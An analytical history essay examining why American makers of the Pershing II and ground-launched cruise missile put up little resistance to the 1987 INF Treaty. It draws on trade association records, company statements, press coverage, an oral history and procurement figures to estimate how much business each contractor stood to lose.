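# Why US missile contractors put up little resistance to the 1987 INF Treaty

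## What the treaty banned and who built the missiles

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed it in Washington on 8 December 1987, and it came into force on 1 June 1988. Over the next three years the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles under it. It was a class ban, meaning that it abolished a whole category of weapon, whereas their earlier agreements had capped numbers. The United States had to scrap the Army's Pershing II ballistic missile and the Air Force's ground-launched cruise missile (GLCM), both of which had reached Europe only four years before the signing. Private companies built both missiles and are not known to have fought the treaty.

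### The 1979 decision

The United States stationed missiles in Europe in response to the SS-20, a mobile missile that the Soviet Union began to deploy in 1977. The SS-20 had a range of about 5,000 kilometres and carried three warheads that could each strike a separate target. It replaced the SS-4 and SS-5, older single-warhead missiles whose liquid fuel made them slow to launch. According to Jonathan Dean, a former American arms negotiator writing in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's 1988 yearbook, NATO governments concluded that the SS-20 could destroy their command posts, ports and nuclear sites in a first strike, though many American experts doubted that it changed the overall balance very much. The Soviet Union had also caught up with the United States in long-range nuclear weapons, which made European officials less sure that an American president would use those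 weapons to defend Europe. The American missiles in Europe, which could reach Soviet territory, were meant to reassure them.

On 12 December 1979 NATO's foreign and defence ministers made what became known as the two-track decision. The alliance would deploy 572 new American missiles, 108 Pershing IIs and 464 GLCMs, starting at the end of 1983. In the meantime the United States would offer to negotiate limits on both sides' missiles of this kind. The ministers expected some American missiles to stay whatever came of the talks, and they set no target number. But their published communiqué said that success in arms control could "modify the scale" of what NATO needed. Anyone with a stake in the production contracts could therefore see, four years before the first missile arrived, that the size of the order might change in negotiations.

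The Carter administration also chose to put the missiles on land rather than on ships, so that Europeans could see them and feel reassured. Dean calls this a serious misreading of European opinion, since large parts of the public did not want that reassurance and marched against the deployment. The choice later affected the manufacturers too, because the treaty banned only missiles launched from the ground.

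Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks on 23 November 1983, the day the first nine Pershing IIs reached an American unit in southern West Germany. Negotiations resumed in March 1985, just as Gorbachev took power, and over the next two and a half years he gave up one Soviet position after another. In July 1987 he agreed to eliminate the missiles in Asia as well as in Europe, which left both countries with none. Reagan had proposed this in 1981, but few had taken it seriously. Chancellor Helmut Kohl of West Germany removed the last obstacle in August by promising to scrap his own forces' 72 older Pershing IA missiles.

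### The terms

The treaty gave each side three years to destroy its intermediate-range missiles, which could fly between 1,000 and 5,500 kilometres, and eighteen months to destroy its shorter-range missiles, which could fly between 500 and 1,000 kilometres. The Pershing II, with a range of about 1,800 kilometres, and the GLCM, with about 2,500, were intermediate-range. The Pershing IA, with a range of about 740 kilometres, was shorter-range.

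The treaty required both countries to destroy launchers and support equipment as well as missiles, but each country removed and kept the nuclear warheads and guidance systems. Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty* describes how crews burned, crushed or exploded rocket stages and cut cruise missile airframes in two while inspectors from the other side watched. From the day the treaty took effect, neither country could produce or flight-test a missile in the banned ranges, or build stages or launchers for one. This mattered most to manufacturers because a production ban closes the line, while destroying missiles already delivered and paid for does not reduce a company's orders.

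The treaty also banned missiles with conventional warheads. According to Dean, a crew could easily swap a conventional warhead for a nuclear one, so an exemption would have been unworkable. The ban therefore ruled out keeping the Pershing II or the GLCM in production as a non-nuclear weapon.

The treaty did not cover missiles launched from aircraft, ships or submarines, ground-launched missiles with ranges below 500 or above 5,500 kilometres, or air defence missiles. The United States had insisted throughout on keeping sea-based missiles and aircraft out of the negotiations, partly because they would have complicated the counting and partly because it held a technical lead in them. Whether the treaty covered a cruise missile depended more on the launcher than on the missile itself. According to the treaty excerpts printed in the Los Angeles Times' *The Washington Summit*, a cruise missile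 test-launched from land did not count as ground-launched if it was not meant for use from the ground and the fixed launcher was used only for tests.

The treaty had no end date, but either side could leave on six months' notice. The United States did so in 2019, after years of accusing Russia of building a missile in the banned range, and the treaty ended on 2 August of that year (Gassert, Geiger and Wentker, *The INF Treaty of 1987*, 2021).

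### How many missiles

Published counts of the American missiles differ. The clearest list is in *INF Treaty* (1988), a fact sheet that the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, sent to Senator Jesse Helms in March of that year. It lists 867 missiles: 247 Pershing IIs, 442 ground-launched cruise missiles (GLCMs) and 178 Pershing IAs. It puts the cost of the Pershing II and GLCM programmes up to then at about $6 billion.

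| | Ready for use in Europe, December 1987 | Treaty memorandum, 1 November 1987 | GAO, March 1988 | Destroyed by May 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pershing II | 108 | 247 | 247 | 234 |
| GLCM | 256 | 442 | 442 | 443 |
| Pershing IA (US-owned) | 0 | 170 | 178 | 169 |
| Total | 364 | 859 | 867 | 846 |

Newspapers used the low figures in the first column, as the Los Angeles Times did when the leaders signed the treaty. Those figures leave out spares and missiles in storage. By Richter's count, the Army had 120 Pershing IIs at three bases in West Germany (the familiar 108 plus 12 spares), 12 at other sites in West Germany and 115 in the United States. Bases in Britain, Italy, Belgium and West Germany had received GLCMs, but the Netherlands had none yet, and the Air Force was well short of its planned 464.

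The treaty's memorandum, in which each government declared what it held on 1 November 1987, lists 859 American missiles. After the signing, the Americans found eight more Pershing IAs, all defective, and reported them to the Soviets, which brings the number to GAO's 867. The governments updated their data as of 1 June 1988 to account for changes before the destruction began. The final figure of 846 comes from that update, which the On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994) uses as its baseline. The agency, the American body that carried out the inspections, says the last GLCM was destroyed on 1 May 1991 and the last Pershing II on 6 May.

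The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles, more than twice as many as the United States, out of a combined 2,692. The Soviet missiles included 654 SS-20s, 80 cruise missiles that had never entered service, and 718 SS-12s, a shorter-range type that made up the largest group. The gap in warheads on deployed missiles was even wider, because each SS-20 carried three. *Implications of the INF Treaty* (Arkin, Norris and Cochran, 1987), a working paper for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group that tracked nuclear arsenals, put the weapons' share of all American and Soviet warheads at about four per cent.

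### The builders

Martin Marietta, an aerospace company, built the Pershing missiles at Orlando, Florida. It had supplied the Army with every version since the first, around 1960. In the early 1970s the Army began work on a version with more range and accuracy. This became the Pershing II, which replaced the American Pershing IAs in Germany one for one. Hercules, a chemicals company with a large rocket propellant business, made the Pershing II's stages at Magna, Utah, near Salt Lake City. The treaty allowed Soviet inspectors to keep a permanent watch at the gate of the Magna plant.

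The GLCM was, as Arkin and colleagues put it, "an almost identical Air Force version" of the Tomahawk, the cruise missile the Navy was buying for its ships and submarines. The Convair division of General Dynamics, in San Diego, had designed the Tomahawk's airframe. The State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001) identifies Air Force Plant 19 in that city as the former GLCM production site. McDonnell Douglas, better known for its airliners and fighters, supplied the guidance system and later also built complete Tomahawks in Titusville, Florida.

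The treaty therefore affected the two missiles' makers differently. It ended the Pershing II, which existed only as a ground-launched missile, but it allowed another missile that shared the GLCM's design and much of its production.

### How the government bought them

The US government was the only domestic customer for either missile, and it decided who built what. A weapon's prime contractor signs the main contract, answers to the Army, Navy or Air Force for the finished product, and hires subcontractors for the parts it does not make. Martin Marietta was the prime contractor for the Pershing II, and Hercules was one of its subcontractors.

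A sole prime contractor has a strong bargaining position once production has begun because the government has no other supplier. To weaken that position, the Pentagon sometimes pays to qualify a second source, a rival company able to build the same weapon. It did this with the Tomahawk family in the early 1980s. General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas had to share their designs and manufacturing methods until either could build the entire missile. The government could then divide each year's order between them and give the larger share to the better offer. Under such an arrangement, neither company can be sure of its volume from one year to the next, even when the total stays the same.

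The planned total rarely stays the same either. The government never signed a single order for all the missiles it planned to buy. A service plans a final quantity, then asks Congress each year for money to buy the next batch, or lot. Congress may grant the full amount, cut it or refuse. The service signs a contract for a given fiscal year's missiles only after Congress has approved the money for that year. Because a missile takes many months to build, a factory keeps working for some time after the last purchase, on money approved earlier. A company can predict its work with some confidence for a couple of years, but has only the service's plan to go on for later years.

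Before the treaty existed, Martin Marietta had already lost more than half of the Pershing II business it might once have hoped for. The Army originally planned to buy 758 missiles, some of them reloads to fire from the same launchers. The United States dropped the reloads in 1982 at the urging of the West German government. According to Arkin and colleagues, planned production then fell from about 385 missiles to 288. The Army's request for fiscal year 1986 was supposed to complete the purchase, but Congress provided for 33 fewer missiles than the Army wanted, and the battalion at Fort Sill, Oklahoma, lost its planned reserve role.

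The GLCM was still in full-scale production when Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty. The Air Force planned to buy 602 of the missiles, more than enough to arm its 116 operational launchers with four each.

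## What the companies said and did about the treaty

General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas therefore still had GLCM orders to defend when Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty. The Senate did not approve it until late May 1988, so opponents had more than five months to try to stop or weaken it. The manufacturers' trade association did not fight the treaty during that time, and the known public statements by Martin Marietta and General Dynamics contain no objection to it. There is much less evidence about what the companies did in private, and most of it dates from before the treaty.

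### The trade association

In its *1987 Annual Report* (1987), the Aerospace Industries Association, the trade body for makers of American aircraft, missiles and spacecraft, called the signing of the treaty the year's "most significant event affecting defense systems". The association listed the missiles that would be eliminated if the Senate approved the treaty and noted that production of other cruise missiles would continue. It gave no view in the report on how senators should vote.

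None of the association's ten priority issues for 1987 concerned arms control. The list included profits under new procurement rules, the cost of companies' own research, a dispute over inventory systems, foreign competition and the industry's poor reputation. The executive committee approved it on 10 August 1987. Three of the committee's eight members came from companies that the treaty would hurt: Caleb Hurtt, president of Martin Marietta; Stanley Pace, chairman of General Dynamics; and Henry Schowengerdt, who ran the aerospace business of Hercules. Sanford McDonnell, chairman of McDonnell Douglas, sat on the larger board of governors. The signing was four months away, but after Gorbachev's concession in July these men could already see that a ban was likely.

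The association's work with Congress that year followed the same pattern. Its staff helped prepare testimony on eight subjects, including export controls, contractor profits and the Clean Air Act, and sent letters or position papers on six more. It also contacted Congress about Israel's use of American military credits after the Israeli government cancelled its Lavi fighter, on which several American companies held contracts. So the association would raise the cancellation of a single weapon programme with Congress, even a foreign one, when its members had money at stake.

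The record for 1988 matters more because the Senate debated the treaty that year. The Aerospace Industries Association listed ten items on its 1988 legislative agenda, from defence procurement and arms sales to hazardous waste and counterfeit bolts. The treaty was not among them, nor was it among the association's ten priority issues for 1989. Hurtt was the association's vice chairman in 1988 and became its chairman for 1989, with Pace as his deputy, so the companies that had lost missiles had plenty of influence over the agenda.

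The association did get involved in another nuclear issue that year, the campaigns around the country for "nuclear free zones", local rules meant to keep nuclear weapons work out of a town or county. It set up a joint task group with its counterpart in the electronics industry to deal with the proposals, which threatened any member with a plant in an affected area. The treaty ended two missiles that only a few members built.

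The association's silence is good evidence that the industry as a whole did not resist the treaty, but weaker evidence about the companies that lost something under it. The association's job was to present its members' consensus on matters where they did not compete. Most members had no part in either missile, and some could expect to gain if NATO spent more on conventional weapons instead. The association might therefore have stayed out of the treaty debate even if Martin Marietta had badly wanted help.

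Don Fuqua, the association's president and a former Florida congressman, reported record sales of $112 billion for 1987 but warned that new orders were growing more slowly, which he attributed to several years of flat or shrinking defence budgets rather than to the treaty. A year later he expected defence sales to fall substantially in the early 1990s and hoped that other business would make up for it. In mid-1988 a federal investigation of procurement fraud, known as Ill Wind, took up much of his attention, but it cannot explain the earlier silence about the treaty, which was already in force when the investigation became public.

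### The companies' public statements

On 24 November 1987, two weeks before the signing, Reagan visited a Martin Marietta plant in Denver. More than 3,000 employees heard him speak, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Says 'Star Wars' Will Change History*. He spoke about the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for shooting down ballistic missiles, but the White House had planned the speech to cover the treaty too. Speechwriters headed their drafts "SDI/INF" (Reagan Library, *11/24/1987 Denver* folder, 1987). Reagan told reporters in Denver that day that the last issues in the negotiations appeared to be settled. When one asked whether he could sell the treaty to the Senate, he replied, "I'll bet we can" (The American Presidency Project, *Remarks on Arms Control and an Informal Exchange With Reporters in Denver*, 1987).

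Tom Pownall, Martin Marietta's chairman, introduced Reagan. According to the Reagan Library transcript (1987), Reagan said he looked forward to a treaty that would eliminate a whole class of missiles, then assured the engineers that they were not building a bargaining chip and that their work "will not be traded away". The coming treaty would eliminate the Pershing II, which their colleagues in Orlando had built. Martin Marietta had just won a $10.8 million contract to study laser experiments in space for SDI.

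Pownall's introduction reveals little about his opinion of the treaty, since a defence contractor can hardly turn down a presidential visit. But at the event, Martin Marietta's best customer presented the treaty to its staff as good news, in the same speech as a promise of more work. Campaigning publicly against the treaty in the following months would have meant contradicting a president the company had just hosted.

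The clearest opinion from inside the company comes from Donald Hickman, who ran the Pershing II programme in Orlando for six or seven years. In an oral history interview published as Orlando Memory's *Donald Hickman* (2014), he called the exchange of the Pershing II for the SS-20 "a big deal" and said he had not realised at the time how important his missile was to the country. He expressed no regret that it had gone. His account is consistent with the company not minding the treaty much, but it cannot substitute for a statement from 1987, because he was speaking 27 years later, was proud of the missile and had every reason to see its removal as a success.

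General Dynamics had a policy of not discussing the politics of its missiles. In early 1982, a few months after huge marches in Europe against the planned missile deployment, a reporter for the San Diego Reader visited the company's Convair plant. Before the tour, regional spokesman Jack Isabel told the reporter "we won't discuss politics" and said national issues were not the company's business. He was willing to talk about the product, and predicted that the cruise missile programme would be around for a long time.

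Ten years later Isabel was still the spokesman, and President George H. W. Bush had just scaled back the Advanced Cruise Missile, an air-launched weapon that Convair also made. The Los Angeles Times' *Convair Layoffs Expected From Cruise Missile Cuts* (1992) reported that layoffs among 2,500 workers were likely from 1994. Isabel said that after that date their jobs were "anyone's guess". The company did not complain in public about these cuts either, though no treaty or foreign government was involved. Its silence about the INF Treaty may therefore have reflected how it usually dealt with its main customer, and is poor evidence that it approved. Once the treaty was in force, Convair's managers worked to receive Soviet inspectors smoothly, and the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets at Convair Plant Are Given Red Carpet Treatment* describes a manager who enrolled in a course on the treaty.

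The companies' explanations for later job losses are weak evidence of the same thing. In November 1988 General Dynamics cut 600 jobs at its missile unit in Pomona, California. According to the Los Angeles Times' *General Dynamics to Cut 600 Jobs at Pomona Missile Unit*, the company blamed falling Navy orders and new competition for work it used to have to itself. But Pomona made ship defences, so nobody would have expected it to blame the treaty. By May 1989 Norman Augustine had become chairman of Martin Marietta and was talking about the soaring price of new weapons, which he called "superinflation" (Los Angeles Times, 1989). Others in the industry expected flat budgets for years.

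Employees were sometimes less guarded than their managers. When Orlando Sentinel cartoonists mocked failed Pershing II test flights in 1982, staff on the programme replied with their own cartoon, which Hickman kept in his papers. Vernon Cole, an electrical worker at Convair, compared the loss of an earlier cruise missile contract to Boeing with the shock of Kennedy's assassination. Workers who felt this way about a lost competition might well have resented the treaty. They also had less protection than their employers, since a company could replace a cancelled missile with a contract in another state, which often would not help its machinists. Any complaints from workers and their unions would be separate from the companies' position.

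### Protest and boycott

The companies may also have stayed silent because the peace movement had made nuclear missiles embarrassing to build. Protesters did single out the companies. On 22 October 1983 about 500 people marched through Orlando under the slogan "Halt the Pershing at its source", and some held candlelit vigils at the Martin Marietta plant on the nights before and after. Bernstein (1983), in *Demonstrating at Weapon World*, reported that the crowd was half the size the organisers had hoped for, and that many of the marchers doubted they could stop the deployment, which began a month later.

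Timmon Wallis, who directs NuclearBan.US, a group that seeks to abolish nuclear weapons, argues in *How Boycott and Divestment Campaigns Helped Halt the Nuclear Arms Race* that campaigns to boycott and divest from nuclear contractors contributed to the shift from Reagan's arms build-up to the treaty. But the companies did not behave as if they wanted to leave the nuclear business. In 1987 Martin Marietta was assembling the Peacekeeper, a new intercontinental nuclear missile, and Hercules was making its third stage. If boycotts had made the companies glad to be rid of the Pershing II, they should have been looking for a way out of the Peacekeeper too. The peace movement more plausibly influenced politicians, who had to win elections.

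### The stock market

Investors had a direct interest in judging how much the treaty would hurt the contractors. In its 14 December issue, published within days of the signing, the trade magazine Aviation Week (1987) reported that the treaty had held aerospace shares back during a broad rise in the market. It also reported that Wall Street analysts were widely recommending Martin Marietta, which built one of the two banned missiles, because of its strong space programmes and recent contracts.

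The two findings are compatible if investors cared less about the missiles than about what might come next. Aerospace shares in general lagged, although most of the companies had nothing to do with the Pershing II or the GLCM, and the magazine mentioned an uncertain outlook for defence spending. The summit also advanced talks on halving long-range missiles, which could well have made the whole sector look less attractive. But the same issue carried an editorial headed "Beating Swords into Swords?", and defence analysts quoted in it predicted that the treaty would speed up an East-West race in advanced conventional weapons. That would mean new orders for much the same companies.

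A week of share prices is rough evidence, especially less than two months after the crash of October 1987, but it suggests that shareholders were less likely to have pushed Martin Marietta's managers to fight the treaty. They could have done so if they feared serious damage to the company, but the analysts advising them evidently expected none.

### Whether Martin Marietta had pushed for the Pershing II

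An accusation that Martin Marietta worked hard to get the Pershing II is the strongest reason to doubt that it gave the missile up easily. *Annals of the Age of Reagan*, a 1981 Village Voice column, argued that the Pershing II existed because the Army and Martin Marietta both needed it. Production of the first Pershings was ending in the early 1970s. Without a successor, the company risked losing its place as a prime contractor, and the Army risked losing its last important nuclear role to the Air Force and the Navy. So the Army paid to develop a new missile that NATO had not asked for, and the appearance of the SS-20 then gave it a justification. The column said that the Soviet design bureau behind the SS-20 had similarly shortened a failed long-range missile to save itself.

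The dates support part of this. Hickman placed the start of advanced development in about 1975, two years before the SS-20 appeared. He also said the system was meant mainly to offset the SS-20, which is its best-known purpose, but that cannot have been true at the start if his dates are right.

The column's account of motives is harder to accept. It cites no documents from the company or the Army, and it gets at least one fact wrong, placing Martin Marietta's headquarters in Florida when a company profile in the Reagan Library puts them in Bethesda, Maryland. The Army also had an ordinary reason to want a new missile, because its Pershing IAs in Germany were getting old, so the contractor's encouragement may not have been the cause.

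Hickman's interview supports the idea that the company and the Army worked as partners. He described a group of four men: himself, the Army's project manager in Huntsville, the general in charge of the Pershing units in Germany and the officer who ran training at Fort Sill. They met at least every six months and became friends. Hickman said that when the general had a problem, he was more likely to call the company than the Army's own project office. He also said that "Pershing always won" in disputes between the company and the Army, though one side or the other might lose out.

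If Martin Marietta did help bring about the Pershing II, it would not necessarily have fought as hard to keep it. In the early 1970s the company had years of development and production ahead of it, but by 1987 the Army had bought nearly all the Pershing IIs it was going to buy. Self-interest could have led the company to lobby for the missile at first and to accept its loss later.

### Whether the companies lobbied in private

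Hickman said that his main job was "keeping it sold". He once told his boss that he could either count screw threads on the factory floor or keep a two-billion-dollar programme sold, but not both. On one visit to Washington he learned that money for the Pershing II was no longer in the next year's budget. Hickman knew a general who, as he remembered it, was in charge of nuclear weapons at NATO. People in Washington told him to fly to Brussels the next day and ask the general to make sure that NATO told the American government how much it needed the missile, and he went.

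A contractor could lobby this way without appearing to, because the request for money would reach Washington as an ally's military judgement, with no company name on it. Hickman did not date the trip or say whether it worked, and he told the story as an example of something that happened all the time. His papers also include a 1981 letter to him from Bill McCollum, a Florida congressman. The company had the contacts and experience to lobby quietly in 1988.

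There is no sign that the method Hickman described was used against the treaty. It depended on officers who wanted the same thing as the company and were free to ask for it. Officers usually had that freedom in a budget dispute, but it would have been much harder to use them against a treaty that their commander-in-chief had signed. The companies could instead have offered technical arguments or campaign donations to the senators and strategists who attacked the treaty.

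Several kinds of record could show whether the contractors or their workers opposed the treaty. The printed Senate hearings of early 1988 list the witnesses, including any contractors who testified. Federal Election Commission filings show what the companies' political committees gave to each senator. Defence contractors gave to members of the defence committees in every election, so a donation to an opponent of the treaty would be significant only if it was larger than usual or came at an unusual time. The private papers of the treaty's opponents would be more revealing. Jesse Helms, who had asked Congress's auditors for the count of missiles, led the opposition in the Senate, and letters to his office from Orlando, San Diego or Magna would be direct evidence. Company board minutes and the Army's correspondence with Martin Marietta would be better still. Union newspapers and the local press,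 including Utah's for the Hercules plant, might show how the workers responded.

The official lobbying register would be of little use as a record of what the companies did. A 1946 law required paid lobbyists to register and report their spending, but in 1954 the Supreme Court narrowed it to direct contact with members of Congress. The register would therefore not have included a trip to see a general in Brussels.

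The trade association recorded its dealings with Congress in enough detail to mention counterfeit bolts, so a campaign against the treaty would very probably have appeared there too. Newspapers and lobbying registers would have missed private conversations, so finding no mention of any in them is almost no evidence that none took place. It is reasonable to conclude that the companies mounted no organised public resistance. They may also never have tried to influence anyone in private, but that is only a guess, and not an especially likely one given what Hickman said about his job.

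The contractors may well have lobbied for something other than the treaty's defeat. A company that expected the Senate to approve the treaty would have done better to ask the Pentagon for other work, and could have done so through the same friendly officers. To outsiders, this would have looked like acceptance of the treaty.

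## How much business the companies stood to lose

The treaty could cost the missile makers only future sales, and by the time Reagan and Gorbachev signed it, the US government had already bought almost all the Pershing IIs and most of the GLCMs it wanted. Martin Marietta probably had the most to lose, but the ban threatened at most about 5 per cent of its expected annual sales, and probably closer to 1 per cent. Some plants stood to lose a larger share of their business than the companies as a whole, and a small subcontractor could have faced a serious loss.

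### Money already spent

By 30 September 1987, the end of the fiscal year, the approved cost of the Pershing II programme had reached $2.60 billion and that of the GLCM $3.45 billion, according to GAO. Buying finished missiles and their equipment accounted for $1.76 billion of the Pershing II total and $2.72 billion of the GLCM total. The GLCM had cost $384 million to develop, compared with $692 million for the Pershing II, presumably because the Air Force could start from the Navy's Tomahawk.

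Not all of that money had gone to the missile companies, since the GLCM total includes $325 million for military construction. The Air Force also planned to reuse 76 launch control centres, worth about $6 million each, and to give the Navy $114 million of missile parts made under existing Air Force contracts. The centres and parts together were worth about $570 million, a sixth of the GLCM's total cost.

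Before the signing, the Natural Resources Defense Council calculated that completing both programmes would take another $254 million, about 4 per cent of their full cost. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Missiles Under Accord Are More Expensive* reported the figure in September 1987. The council put spending up to then at $2.46 billion on the Pershing II and $3.45 billion on the GLCM. Its Pershing figure matches GAO's if one leaves out the $137 million that the Army had spent on modifying missiles already in service, so the $254 million was money for fiscal 1988 and later.

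### How close the production lines were to closing

The quantities below come from Arkin and colleagues and the treaty's memorandum. The procurement dollar figures come from the Aerospace Industries Association's *Facts and Figures*, a statistical yearbook the trade body compiled from Pentagon budget documents.

| | Pershing II | GLCM |
|---|---|---|
| Planned purchase before the treaty | 288 | 602 |
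| Missiles declared on 1 November 1987 | 247 | 442 |
| Missiles ordered in fiscal 1987 | none | 76 |
| Procurement money, fiscal 1987 | $26.8 million | $110.7 million |
| Procurement money, fiscal 1988 (estimate) | $6.7 million | $4.1 million |
| Procurement money, fiscal 1989 (request) | none | $0.6 million |

The Army bought no Pershing IIs in fiscal 1987. That year began in October 1986, nine months before Gorbachev agreed to give up the missiles in Asia, so the treaty cannot explain why the orders stopped. The Army had reached the end of its purchase. *Martin Bets on Orlando and Wins the Pershing Missile Contract* (2010), a blog post based on William Harwood's 1993 history of the company, says that Martin Marietta built 276 of the missiles, only 12 short of the reduced plan of 288. In November 1987 the government declared 29 fewer missiles than the company had built, about the number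 one would expect the Army to have used in test flights.

The GLCM line had more production left. In fiscal 1987 the Air Force ordered 76 missiles for $110.7 million, or about $1.5 million each. The table lists no missiles for the next two years, but that does not show what the Air Force would have bought without a treaty. The Pentagon had already taken the expected savings out of its amended budget requests for both years, as GAO noted, and the trade association published its yearbook after that.

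The earlier plan gives a better idea of the remaining business. The Air Force meant to buy 602 GLCMs and had 442 in November 1987, which leaves 160. Because the missiles take so long to build, it had probably not yet received any of the 76 ordered in fiscal 1987. If so, it had at most 84 left to order, and fewer after allowing for those fired in tests. At $1.5 million each, 84 missiles would have cost about $125 million, well within the council's $254 million for finishing both programmes. General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas therefore stood to lose roughly one more year's order, which they would have had to share with each other and their suppliers.

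Even in fiscal 1987, the two missiles together accounted for less than 2 per cent of the roughly $8.4 billion that the services spent buying the missiles in the association's table. The Navy's Tomahawk order that year was worth more than six times the GLCM order.

### Martin Marietta's exposure

The Pentagon estimated that the treaty would save it $219 million on the two missiles in fiscal 1988 and $240 million in fiscal 1989, assuming the Senate approved the treaty by 1 April 1988. Martin Marietta had sales of $4.75 billion and earnings of $202 million in 1986, according to the company profile in the Reagan Library. If the company had lost the whole $240 million, the loss would have equalled about 5 per cent of its 1986 sales.

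Martin Marietta could not have lost that much, because the estimate covers both missiles and the company did not build the GLCM. The estimate also includes the cost of running the missile units, and much of that was soldiers' pay, which never reached a contractor. GAO reported in 1989 that the Pentagon had authorised more than 15,500 military posts and about 1,100 civilian ones for the two missiles when the treaty took effect. The Pentagon did not plan to cut its total personnel by that many, because it meant to use the people elsewhere.

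The Pentagon expected to save $459 million over two years, but the council put the remaining cost of finishing the two programmes, including development, purchasing and construction, at only about $254 million. At least $200 million of the savings must therefore have come from something else, probably mostly the cost of running the programmes.

The Army's estimate is more useful because it covers the Pershing alone. Its Missile Command calculated that ending the Pershing II programme early, rather than in 1995 as planned since 1975, would save $1,223 million between April 1988 and September 1995, or about $163 million a year. Even if every dollar had gone to Martin Marietta, that yearly amount would be 3.4 per cent of the company's 1986 sales. But $918.5 million of the total was for operating and maintaining the missiles. The rest was $241.9 million for procurement and $62.5 million for research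 and development, which together come to about $41 million a year.

| Loss assumed for Martin Marietta | Amount per year | Share of 1986 sales |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's fiscal 1989 saving on both missiles | $240 million | 5.1% |
| Pentagon's fiscal 1988 saving on both missiles | $219 million | 4.6% |
| All Pershing costs to 1995, yearly average | $163 million | 3.4% |
| Pershing procurement and research only, yearly average | $41 million | 0.9% |
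| Pershing II procurement in fiscal 1987 | $27 million | 0.6% |

The last two rows are closest to what Martin Marietta could have expected to lose, though they are not exact. The company may have earned something from the maintenance budget by repairing equipment or sending engineers to the units, which would raise the figure. But it had to share the procurement money with Hercules and other subcontractors, and some of the research money may have stayed in Army laboratories. The true share was probably around 1 per cent, and it is hard to see how it could have been near 3.4 per cent.

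Martin Marietta earned a little over four cents on each dollar of sales in 1986. At that rate, $41 million of sales would have produced less than $2 million of its $202 million in annual earnings. Mature production work may have earned more than the company's average margin, since the trade association says that programmes become more profitable when they move from development into production. Even at two or three times that margin, few shareholders would have noticed the loss, which fits the recommendations that Wall Street analysts were giving the company's shares that December.

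### The other companies

General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas also had little to lose. Neither could have lost more than the GLCM money, and the Air Force's last GLCM order was small compared with either company's aircraft work. In the year it spent $110.7 million on GLCMs, the Air Force spent $2.7 billion on General Dynamics' F-16 fighter. The Air Force and Navy together spent $3.8 billion on McDonnell Douglas's F-15 and F/A-18 fighters.

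The fighter and GLCM sums overstate what the two companies received, because other firms made the engines and much of the equipment. But even if General Dynamics had kept the entire GLCM order, it would have been worth only about 4 per cent of the F-16 purchase, and the F-16 was one of the company's many products. For McDonnell Douglas, the entire order would have been worth about 3 per cent of the purchase of the two fighters.

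Hercules's potential loss is harder to estimate because it received only part of Martin Marietta's contract. All Pershing II procurement in fiscal 1987 came to $26.8 million, so Hercules's share must have been smaller. Once missile purchases ended, the Army would have needed few new rocket stages from Hercules's Magna plant, except perhaps to replace old ones. Hercules also supplied motors for about a dozen other missiles on the trade association's list.

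### The missiles that might have come next

These sums leave out sales of successor missiles, which a class ban also rules out. A successor can be worth much more than the last few orders for the current model. Martin Marietta knew this from experience, because each Pershing had led to the next. According to the blog post's summary of Harwood's account, the whole Pershing family brought the company $4 billion over 34 years.

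A new version in the 1990s might have been worth a lot. The Pershing II cost $2.6 billion over its first 13 years, or about $200 million a year, unadjusted for inflation. If Martin Marietta had expected another programme of that size and kept all the money, it would have lost the equivalent of about 4 per cent of its 1986 sales every year for a decade or more, a much stronger reason to oppose the treaty than losing $41 million a year.

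But Martin Marietta would have had to discount that prospect heavily, because the West German government had refused the reloads and protesters had marched against the missile. Arkin and colleagues concluded in December 1987 that NATO could introduce no new large land-based nuclear missiles, for political reasons. They were writing about the period after the treaty, but most of the political obstacles they had in mind predated it. Even without the treaty, a manager in Orlando would have found it hard to believe that West Germany would accept a Pershing III, and the Army had no other obvious place to put one.

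The GLCM's makers had even less to lose in this respect. The Navy would still be a buyer for any improved Tomahawk, although the ban closed off a possible future market for a conventionally armed ground-launched version.

### Orlando, San Diego and the suppliers

A loss that averages 1 per cent across a company might be half the work at one factory, and the people who work there vote for members of Congress. Martin Marietta employed more than 68,000 people, but the almost 15,000 in the Denver area worked mainly on space systems and computing and had no stake in the Pershing.

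The number of Pershing jobs in Orlando can only be estimated. Martin Marietta's sales in 1986 were about $70,000 per employee, so $41 million a year of Pershing work would have supported about 600 people, some of them at subcontractors. This estimate is more likely too high than too low, because the missile was at the end of its production run and a company needs the most engineers when it develops a weapon and first learns to make it. Bastian Hello, a senior vice president at the aircraft maker Rockwell, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Budget Cuts May Sting State's Defense Firms* that a mature programme spends more of its money on materials and needs fewer people.

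Six hundred jobs would matter to Orlando, but the plant did not depend on them. In March 1990, almost two years after the treaty ended Pershing production, an Orlando Sentinel investigation described Martin Marietta as Florida's biggest industrial employer (listed by IRE, an association of investigative journalists, 1990).

General Dynamics' Convair division employed 8,800 of the company's 16,500 workers in San Diego during a machinists' strike in the 1980s, according to the Los Angeles Times' *General Dynamics to Replace Strikers*. Besides cruise missiles, Convair's machinists made the Atlas rocket and DC-10 airliner fuselages. A few years after the treaty, about 2,000 Convair workers made Tomahawks (Los Angeles Times, 1991).

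In fiscal 1987 the Air Force ordered 76 GLCMs and the Navy ordered 324 Tomahawks, or about one Air Force missile for every four Navy missiles. If 2,000 people at Convair built the Navy's missiles, the GLCM would have occupied fewer than 500 more, or about one Convair worker in twenty. This rough estimate assumes that Convair had as many people on Tomahawks in 1987 as in 1991, and that it won a similar share of both orders in its competition with McDonnell Douglas. The real number could easily have been half as large or twice as large.

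The local labour market gave these workers some protection. During the strike, the company advertised for 3,000 replacements. Tom Roberts, the union's chief negotiator, doubted that it could find them because San Diego had so few skilled people to spare. New staff would also need security clearances, which he expected to take another six months. Roberts had good reason to say this during a strike, but if he was even partly right, a company with defence orders to fill would have wanted to keep its trained and cleared machinists when the GLCM ended.

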